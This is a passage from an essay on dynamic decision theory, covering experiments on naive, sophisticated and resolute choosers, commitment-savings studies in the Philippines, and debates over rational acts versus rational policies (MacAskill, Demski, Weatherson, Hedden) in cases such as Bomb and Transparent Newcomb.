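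Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to classify individuals. In one of their decision trees, a player can leave at the start with a 0.25 chance of £31 and otherwise £1. If she continues, she has a 0.75 chance of getting nothing and a 0.25 chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for certain and a 0.8 chance of £50. Suppose in advance she prefers a 0.2 chance of £50 to her other prospects, but would take the £30 if she considered the second choice alone.

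| Way of choosing | First choice | Second choice | Prospect at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Goes on | Takes £30 | 0.25 chance of £30, otherwise nothing |
| Sophisticated | Leaves | None | 0.25 chance of £31, otherwise £1 |
| Resolute | Goes on | Gambles | 0.20 chance of £50, otherwise nothing |

Hey and Lotito gave fifty students at the University of York twelve decision trees in sets of four. The students had fifteen minutes per set to practise on the trees and bid for the right to play them. Hey and Lotito then used each student's twelve bids and choices in the trees to work out which way of choosing fitted that student best. They classified 25 students as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. Among the 28 whose attitudes to risk clearly departed from expected utility, they classified 15 as naive, 12 as resolute and 1 as sophisticated.

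Hey and Lotito inferred the students' plans because plans are hard to observe. A student has no incentive to report her plan honestly, and being asked may prompt her to make one. If the experimenter forces her to carry out the plan she reports, reporting it commits her to it. The classification is also uncertain because people who answer the same question twice give different answers about 25–35% of the time. Hey and Lotito hadn't expected so many resolute students, and suggest that the long practice time may have helped them settle on a plan.

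Even the 20 resolute students may not have acted against their preferences. None of the trees offered the choice between the sure amount and the gamble without an earlier risk, so the experiment does not directly show which these students would have preferred without one. Someone like Machina's agent, who still takes into account a risk she has survived, would make the same choices and prefer the gamble when she took it.

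Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, tested directly whether past risks affect people's choices. Their 377 participants each had one real task, which could end in a choice between £8 for certain and a 0.8 chance of £14. One group chose straight away. A second group first had to survive a single risk, with a one-in-four chance of survival, and a third had to survive six smaller risks with the same overall chance. In these groups, 48, 50 and 46 people respectively made the choice.

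About half the participants gambled, and the groups did not differ significantly. On Machina's view, people with preferences like Allais's should gamble more often after an earlier risk, but participants gambled slightly less often after one. With only about fifty choices in each group, the test could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The experimenters also didn't ask anyone to make a plan, so the result counts more clearly against Machina's account of how people choose than against the possibility of resolve.

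*Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, by Caferra, Hey and colleagues, reports a more recent experiment with 116 students at the University of Bari. In each of 35 problems, the students divided money between two options in two stages, and had to estimate the probabilities by watching squares change colour. Half of the students could win money and half could not.

| Best-fitting description | Paid students | Unpaid students |
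|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximiser | 57% | 67% |
| Resolute | 36% | 24% |
| Myopic | 5% | 9% |
| Sophisticated | 2% | 0% |

These figures seem to conflict with the York experiment, where half the students were naive, partly because the two studies classify students differently. Caferra and colleagues define a myopic student as one who treats each stage as if it were the last, whereas the naive students in York were assumed to plan ahead and then depart from their plans. The low figure for sophistication is also partly due to the method, which favours simpler models. The sophisticated model came second for 47% of the paid students, often behind the expected utility model, which has fewer parameters.

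Georgalos (2016) found nearly the opposite in an investment experiment. Among participants who cared whether they knew the probabilities, most were sophisticated, and only a few were naive or resolute. *When Allais meets Ulysses*, which compares the same people's choices across several problems, reports that the size of the probabilities also has an important effect on whether people break some of the principles. None of these percentages is therefore a reliable estimate of the share of resolute people in the population.

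### Savers who bind themselves

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly studied people who restrict their own choices. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer an account from which savers could not withdraw until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The bank allowed earlier withdrawals only in emergencies, such as illness or a death in the family, and paid the same interest as on an ordinary account. After surveying 1,777 current and former clients, the researchers offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, and 202 (28%) opened one.

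A year later, average savings in the group assigned to receive the offer, including people who had turned it down, had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group. The difference was 81% of the group's average savings before the experiment. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions had shown more patience about distant rewards than about immediate ones were more likely to open an account. This suggests some of them foresaw a problem and acted as a sophisticated agent would. But the demand for accounts doesn't show that their preferences would have reversed. As Ashraf and colleagues point out, people who simply find temptation a burden would also want to restrict their access to the money.

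The account stopped savers from withdrawing money but didn't require them to make further deposits. Of the 202 savers, 167 also bought a locked box for coins and small notes. Only the bank had a key, but savers could easily have broken the box open. The account was therefore something like Ulysses's rope for money already in the bank, but savers had to rely on resolve or habit to put more in.

Researchers have since studied which restrictions help. A 2021 bulletin by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reviews twelve evaluations of 21 savings products and concludes that no single design suits everyone. In *When Commitment Fails*, another study in the Philippines, savers set their own penalty for missing regular instalments. Average savings rose sharply, but some people may still have chosen penalties that left them worse off.

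Evidence about ability matters to the philosophical question. If nobody could keep to a plan after coming to prefer something else, advising people to be resolute would be pointless. Someone who knows that she can't do it has good reason to open a restricted account instead. But a choice isn't rational just because people can make it, as Larry's case shows, or because many people do. Half the York students were naive, although in the tree with the £30 a naive player does worse than a sophisticated one whatever happens.

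Calling the Philippine accounts a success because people saved more gives more weight to what the savers wanted when they opened the accounts than to what they might have wanted a few months later. That may be right, especially if the later wish to spend was brief and the savers regretted it. But justifying it requires a theory of which preferences should count, because the bank's records show only how much people saved.

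## Are the rational policy and the rational action answers to different questions?

Someone can praise the Philippine savers for opening restricted accounts and still think that a saver who could reach her money would be right to spend it. Which arrangement to make and what to do with the money may be separate questions. If so, the best policy can prescribe something other than the best act without either verdict being mistaken.

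*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) derives two such verdicts from a single model of Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing is the best act, because it adds $1,000 whatever the predictor has done. But the prediction may depend on which decision theory the agent has. Suppose the transparent box holds *x* and the opaque box may hold *z*. If a theory makes her two-box with probability *p*, and the predictor then expects two-boxing with probability *q*(*p*), having that theory is worth

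*p* × *x* + (1 − *q*(*p*)) × *z*

Raising *p* slightly gains *x* per unit of *p* and loses *z* times the rate at which *q* rises with *p*. If *q* always rises faster than *x*/*z*, which is 0.001 with the usual amounts, the best theory to have is one that always one-boxes, as EDT does. If *q* always rises more slowly, CDT is best.

The best theory can also be one that mixes one-boxing and two-boxing. Suppose the transparent box held $500,000, and the predictor expected two-boxing with probability *p*² when the agent two-boxed with probability *p*. Two-boxing would still be the better act every time, but two-boxing a quarter of the time would be worth 0.25 × $500,000 + (1 − 0.0625) × $1,000,000 = $1,062,500, more than always one-boxing ($1,000,000) or always two-boxing ($500,000).

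### MacAskill's two verdicts

The philosopher Will MacAskill used this kind of distinction against functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of updateless choice. An agent who follows FDT picks the answer that would have the best results if her decision procedure gave that answer everywhere it is run or simulated. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, recommend it because agents who follow it end up with more utility. They add that a parent would be glad to hear a beloved daughter had adopted it, and that it would therefore be strange if another theory of rationality were correct.

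In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) replies with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but a long-dead predictor put a bomb in it if she expected the agent to take the right-hand box. She made her prediction by simulating the agent, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see a bomb in the left-hand box, and nobody will ever predict the agent's choices again.

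Suppose the simulated agent also saw a bomb. An agent whose policy is to take the left-hand box then loses nothing unless the predictor errs, while one whose policy is to take the right-hand box almost certainly loses $100. Taking the left-hand box is the better policy unless burning to death is as bad as losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. FDT therefore recommends taking the left-hand box, even with the bomb in it. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most utility. By that principle, the agent should take the right-hand box and pay the $100.

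He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which procedure an agent should run, whereas CDT and EDT evaluate acts directly. Chess has a similar distinction. A player wins by checkmate, but does better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. A move that breaks one of these rules may still be the winning move.

MacAskill proposes judging acts, characters, rules and procedures separately, each by its own expected utility. He calls this global expected utility theory and prefers a causal version. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Defecting can be the right act even when a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for example because others can recognise cooperators and seek them out. Like Parfit, he accepts that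 a good disposition can produce an irrational act. He objects only to the phrase "rational irrationality", because it suggests that the act is both rational and irrational.

This view gives up the claim that an agent who rationally adopts a policy can rationally carry it out. It also greatly weakens the argument from the daughter. Which theory a parent should hope his daughter follows depends on the world she will live in. MacAskill points out that if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed something else. The best procedure for a human being probably isn't any of these theories, since nobody has time to calculate expected utilities at every moment.

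Other philosophers also doubt that one can pick a theory by how much its followers win. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, notes that for almost any two theories there are cases in which one does better on average, and describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees that one-boxers' riches don't vindicate EDT, because EDT's success doesn't carry over to other problems. But Greene still judges theories by their success, and takes this as a reason to look for one whose success does carry over.

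One of MacAskill's objections is weaker, because a policy can depend on what the agent learns. Abram Demski had suggested to him that FDT should do best as judged by an agent's initial probabilities. MacAskill answered that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then learned that she prefers hummus, would have to choose avocado. Suppose she initially gave avocado a 60% chance of being her favourite, and her favourite is worth 1 and the other sandwich 0. By those probabilities, always choosing avocado is worth 0.6, while choosing whichever she turns out to prefer is worth 1. So under the policy that is best by her initial probabilities, she chooses hummus, as Demski replied.

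Judging characters separately may not add much to judging acts. Ethicists have made a similar move from act consequentialism, which judges acts by their consequences, to global consequentialism, which also judges motives and procedures by theirs. One reason was that a theory of acts seems to leave out what sort of person to be. Thornley argues that this objection fails. A theory of acts can at least imply that someone should train herself to be a cooperator, because training is itself an act. If so, MacAskill's global theory mostly gives a name to what causal decision theorists already say about training oneself to one-box.

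### Acts, policies and agents

Cole Wyeth divides the subject into three theories. A theory of action is about the best thing for a decision-maker to do when treated as separate from the rest of the world. A theory of policy is about the best rule to follow if others can react to the rule itself. A theory of agents is about the best thing to build out of physical parts, so hardware and computation time also matter.

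Wyeth's attitude to Newcomb's problem shows how the first two theories differ. He would take both boxes if he were sure that he wasn't a simulation. But if he were designing a machine for a world full of Newcomb-style predictors, he would design it to take only one. The third theory can have stranger results. If a flood is coming, the best thing to build may be a boat, which makes no decisions. And being the best possible agent might require rewiring one's whole brain, which doesn't help someone who has to decide now whether to take one box or both.

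A change of vocabulary might end the disagreement if it is partly about which question to ask. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied 2026) proposes leaving the word "rational" to academic decision theorists. An agent would make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing, and "commitment theory" would study what that covers. An agent who had made this commitment would take the bomb and agree that doing so was irrational.

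Schmied also finds a gap in MacAskill's proposal. If the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a digit of π, an agent who knows the digit will think a policy of paying is just as bad as the act of paying, so judging policies separately doesn't help. Someone who judged policies by what she believed before calculating the digit would still favour paying, but MacAskill's definition doesn't require this.

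The change of vocabulary gives up something that many defenders of FDT care about. One reader objected that the meaning of "rational" matters more than making particular recommendations easier to accept. Another was happy to say that the rational procedure sometimes produces an irrational act, much as judging acts and judging rules can conflict in utilitarian ethics. Schmied replied that defenders of FDT are right to hold a much stranger view, that the act itself is correct. This disagreement is real for someone facing the bomb, because agreeing to use two words doesn't settle which box she should take.

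### An empty box in plain sight

Demski's *Coherent Care* tries to show that the two questions aren't fully separate. His main example is Transparent Newcomb, in which an agent can see into two boxes, a small one containing $1,000 and a large one. Before she arrives, a predictor works out what she would do if she saw that the large box was empty. If he expects her to leave the small box, he puts $1,000,000 in the large one. Suppose she arrives and sees that the large box is empty.

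If the predictor is right 99% of the time, her policies have these values before he makes his prediction:

| If the large box is empty | If the large box is full | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Take both | 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,990 |
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 |
| Take the small box | Take both | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 |
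| Take the small box | Leave the small box | 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10,990 |

Under the best policy, an agent who sees an empty large box leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. Updateless decision theory endorses this choice, but according to both CDT and EDT she should take the $1,000, since she can see there is nothing else to win.

The verdict depends on what the predictor considers. If he predicted what she would do on seeing a full large box, her best policy would be to take the small box only when the large one was empty. That policy is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010. Taking the $1,000 beside the empty box would then fit both her policy and her preference, and the two would conflict only when she saw the million.

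### Advising someone and designing a procedure

MacAskill and Wyeth would say that the table ranks policies and that the agent at the empty box has to choose an act. Demski's reply begins by distinguishing two ways of using a decision theory. An adviser takes someone already facing a choice, with certain beliefs and available acts, and tells her what to do. A designer writes a procedure that chooses an act in any such situation, then tests how well it does in a problem. The procedure can run more than once in the same problem, as when the predictor uses it to work out what the agent would do.

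By itself, this only restates the view that Demski opposes, which separates advice about acts from the design of policies. So he next argues that describing someone's beliefs and options isn't enough to define a decision problem. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people likely to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Suppose half the population has the lesion, including 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. CDT is usually said to recommend smoking to those who enjoy it, and EDT to recommend against it because smoking is evidence of having the lesion.

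But if everyone followed CDT and enjoyed smoking, everyone would smoke, and only half the smokers would have the lesion. An agent who knew this about people like herself couldn't believe that the 80% and 20% figures applied to her. Demski concludes that a follower of CDT who understands herself can never face the problem as described. An adviser who looks only at someone's beliefs and options would miss this, because the beliefs are consistent with one another.

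He calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it gives the agent match what happens when she uses that procedure. He thinks it is unfair to misdescribe a problem to an agent and then blame her for a bad result. Transparent Newcomb raises a similar worry, since a perfect predictor would never show an empty large box to someone who would then leave the small one. But unlike the lesion problem, Transparent Newcomb has a mechanical way to put any procedure into it: check what the procedure does on seeing an empty large box, then fill the box or leave it empty accordingly.

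This is a good reason to be careful about blaming a theory for results its followers could never get, but a weaker reason to stop advising people whose beliefs are wrong. David Lewis thought a decision theory should still be able to advise an agent who is somewhat irrational, at least about herself. A smoker who wrongly believes the 80% applies to her still has to decide whether to smoke. Demski accepts that real agents can be badly mistaken and that learning won't always correct them. He treats calibration as a convenient stand-in for a proper account of how an agent comes to understand the problem she faces.

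### Which beliefs have to be accurate?

Demski describes two versions of calibration that favour different theories. The looser version lets the predictor consult the procedure about an empty box that never exists. When the agent really sees an empty box, she can then be certain that it is empty. If we rank procedures by their average results in such problems, those that leave the small box rank highest, as in the table.

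The stricter version also requires that the predictor give the procedure only accurate beliefs. He can't ask what it would do if it knew the box was empty, because the box may turn out to be full. He can only ask what an agent would do if she saw what looked like an empty box and knew she might exist only in his imagination. As in Newcomb's problem, even a causal decision theorist can then decide to leave the small box because she suspects she is a simulation.

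The policy and the action agree on the stricter version only because she isn't sure what she sees, whereas on the looser version she is sure and they still conflict. Demski prefers the looser version because it covers more problems, though he says he could come to think that both versions cover the same problems.

Even then, the conclusion that she should leave the money requires ranking procedures by their average results. MacAskill could accept every figure in the table and reply that the figures only measure how good procedures are. In a comment below MacAskill's article, Demski had defended the same standard for Bomb. He argued that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to face it, and that this specification supplies the probabilities for judging them. Of a trillion trillion agents who would take the left-hand box, about one burns and the others each save $100. That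 explains why a designer would accept the risk, but the agent who sees the bomb already knows that she will burn if she takes that box.

Demski also admits that his standard doesn't yield a single procedure that is best in every problem. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 before the toss if the coin is fair. If the coin lands heads only once in a thousand tosses, the policy is worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90. Once either coin has landed tails, heads has a probability of zero, so someone has to supply the procedure with the earlier probabilities.

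### Should an agent's choices work against one another?

The last step is meant to connect designing a procedure with advising someone who uses it. Demski observes that an agent in nature is a large collection of parts with a shared purpose. A chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, and its heart pumps blood to the rest of its body. An agent's decisions are likewise related, and good advice should serve the purposes they share rather than treat one agent as several by setting its decisions against one another.

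He suggests that one way to test for conflict is to ask whether some other procedure would be better by some of the preferences the agent has at each of her choices and worse by none. Refusing to pay fails this test in the version of counterfactual mugging where an agent who always pays comes out ahead however the coin lands.

The empty-box case passes the same test. If the agent judges by what she now knows, leaving the small box costs her $1,000, so a procedure that leaves it is worse by her preferences at that choice. Her choices conflict only if she has to rank them by a purpose she shares with the agent who might have seen a full box. Demski allows that she may not share that purpose, just as he does for an agent who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. His argument therefore refutes an adviser who tells people to undermine themselves for nothing, but not one who tells an agent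 that cares only about the actual world to take the $1,000.

### The Single Choice Principle

Brian Weatherson has defended the Single Choice Principle, which challenges both sides. According to this principle, an agent who has only one real choice to make must reach the same answer whether they decide in advance or when they face the choice. On this view, "What should I do if the ball is white?" and "The ball is white, so what should I do?" are the same question asked at different times. In Schwarz's terms, a choosable policy must be implementable whenever there is just one choice to implement.

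The cautious agent in Raiffa's tree violates the principle. Her only choice comes after she draws a white ball. She plans to play safe at that point, but prefers to gamble once she has drawn the ball. Weatherson uses two small trees to argue that the principle permits only the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*, and an agent with that function maximises expected utility. Suppose an agent with risk function *r* reaches a choice with probability *p*, and can then take a sure utility *u* or a gamble worth 1 with probability *q* and otherwise 0. When she reaches the choice, she is indifferent between the two options if *u* = *r*(*q*).

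- If she gets 0 when she doesn't reach the choice, she is indifferent in advance only if *r*(*p*) × *r*(*q*) = *r*(*pq*). Among increasing functions, this leaves only powers, *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ.
- If she gets 1 when she doesn't reach the choice, she is indifferent in advance only if *r*(*q*) + *r*(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*(*q*)) = *r*(1 − *p* + *pq*). With *p* and *q* both 0.5, a power function satisfies this only if 2 × 2ᵏ = 3ᵏ + 1, and the only positive solution is *k* = 1.

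The cautious agent has *k* = 2, so she passes the first test but fails the second. Passing the first test is why she kept to her plan when an orange ball paid nothing.

She can object that the two questions differ because the earlier one concerns a whole gamble and the later one only a part of it. This is another form of Machina's objection to separability. Weatherson can't answer it by pointing to a loss, since he accepts that violating the principle doesn't expose anyone to a money pump. He has to rely on the idea that supposing the ball is white should lead to the same decision as learning that it is. Someone who cares about the shape of whole gambles has already rejected that idea, attractive as it is.

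The principle also bears on the empty box. Suppose the agent decides what to do after the prediction but before she looks:

| Theory | Before she looks | When she sees an empty large box |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take the small box | Take it |
| EDT | Leave it | Take it |
| Updateless decision theory | Leave it | Leave it |

When the agent decides after the prediction, only EDT gives different answers to the two questions. If she decides before it, CDT also favours planning to leave the small box. A causal decision theorist can reply that adopting a plan the predictor will detect is a real choice with its own effects, so the principle that the two answers must agree doesn't apply. Weatherson thinks this principle, together with further assumptions, supports a version of CDT that requires choices to be ratifiable. But the principle doesn't by itself rule out updateless choice, because an agent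 can also satisfy it by answering both questions from the earlier point of view.

### Hedden on the agent at a moment

Weatherson's principle still compares what someone decides at two times. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) argues that the requirements of rationality apply only to an agent at a single time. On this view, what she ought to do depends on her present beliefs and desires, and her options are the decisions she can make now. If she gives a friend pills that she has good reason to think are painkillers, she does what she ought to do, even if the pills are rat poison. Likewise, if she later fails to carry out her decision, that can't make the decision irrational now.

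Hedden's view gives a clear answer when someone doubts her self-control. Suppose an editor asks her to write a review. Accepting and writing it is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. It seems that she ought to accept and write it, but also that she ought not to accept if she will never write it. On Hedden's view, writing the review isn't yet among her options, because she can now only decide to accept and write it or decide to decline. If the first decision gives her a 40% chance of finishing, its expected value is 4, and she should decline. If it gives her a 70% chance, its expected value is 7, and she should accept.

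Hedden uses the same idea against money pump arguments, which depend on the assumption that we can judge a whole sequence of acts for rationality. If the agent can decide only what to do now, the sequence was never one of her options, and none of the acts in it need be irrational. On this view, paying twice to end up where she began was not in itself a mistake by the naive agent. A critic of her preferences would have to find a fault in them at a single time.

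Some will find this too forgiving, especially if the agent could see both payments coming. Hedden's view still implies that if she knew at the start that she could make a decision that would keep her from paying, she should have made it. But if no such decision was available, blaming her for the loss means blaming the self at one time for what the self at another time does.

The view has an odd result in the toxin puzzle. Because it treats decisions as the options, all the benefits of a decision count in its favour, including those that don't come from carrying it out. If the agent can decide at midnight to drink, she should, because that decision brings her the million. In the afternoon she should decide not to drink. Neither decision is irrational, and together they are worth 100. Kavka's difficulty is now only whether she can make the first decision while foreseeing the second.

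Under Hedden's restriction to the present, the past can still matter to an agent who remembers it. Machina's agent at 9:05 knows that an orange ball would have paid $1M, and may care about that now. An updateless agent may still remember her original probabilities and want to act on them. Hedden does deny that a plan binds someone whose present beliefs and desires give it no weight.

### What should the agent at the empty box do?

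Before the predictor makes his prediction, an agent who can make herself into someone who would leave the small box has good reason to do so on any of these views. The views separate once she is looking at an empty large box:

| View | What she should do now | What it implies about the policy of leaving the small box |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's | Take the $1,000 | It was good to have, but the act it produces is irrational. |
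| Wyeth's division | Take it, if she wants a theory of action | A designer should build it into a machine that will face such predictors. |
| Demski's | Leave it, if she shares a purpose with the agent who might have seen a full box | It sets the standard for the act too. |
| Weatherson's principle | Whatever it was right to decide in advance about this one choice | Policy and act can't come apart here. |
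| Hedden's | Decide by what she now believes and wants | Her earlier decision has no authority of its own. |

MacAskill's agent is choosing an act, so she should take the money. But believing the theory won't make her the sort of person who leaves the money, and someone who accepts Parfit's view of the toxin puzzle has the same difficulty. Demski's agent can become that sort of person just by accepting his argument. If the predictor has made one of his rare mistakes, Demski's agent gets nothing, and she would not have done worse by taking the small box.
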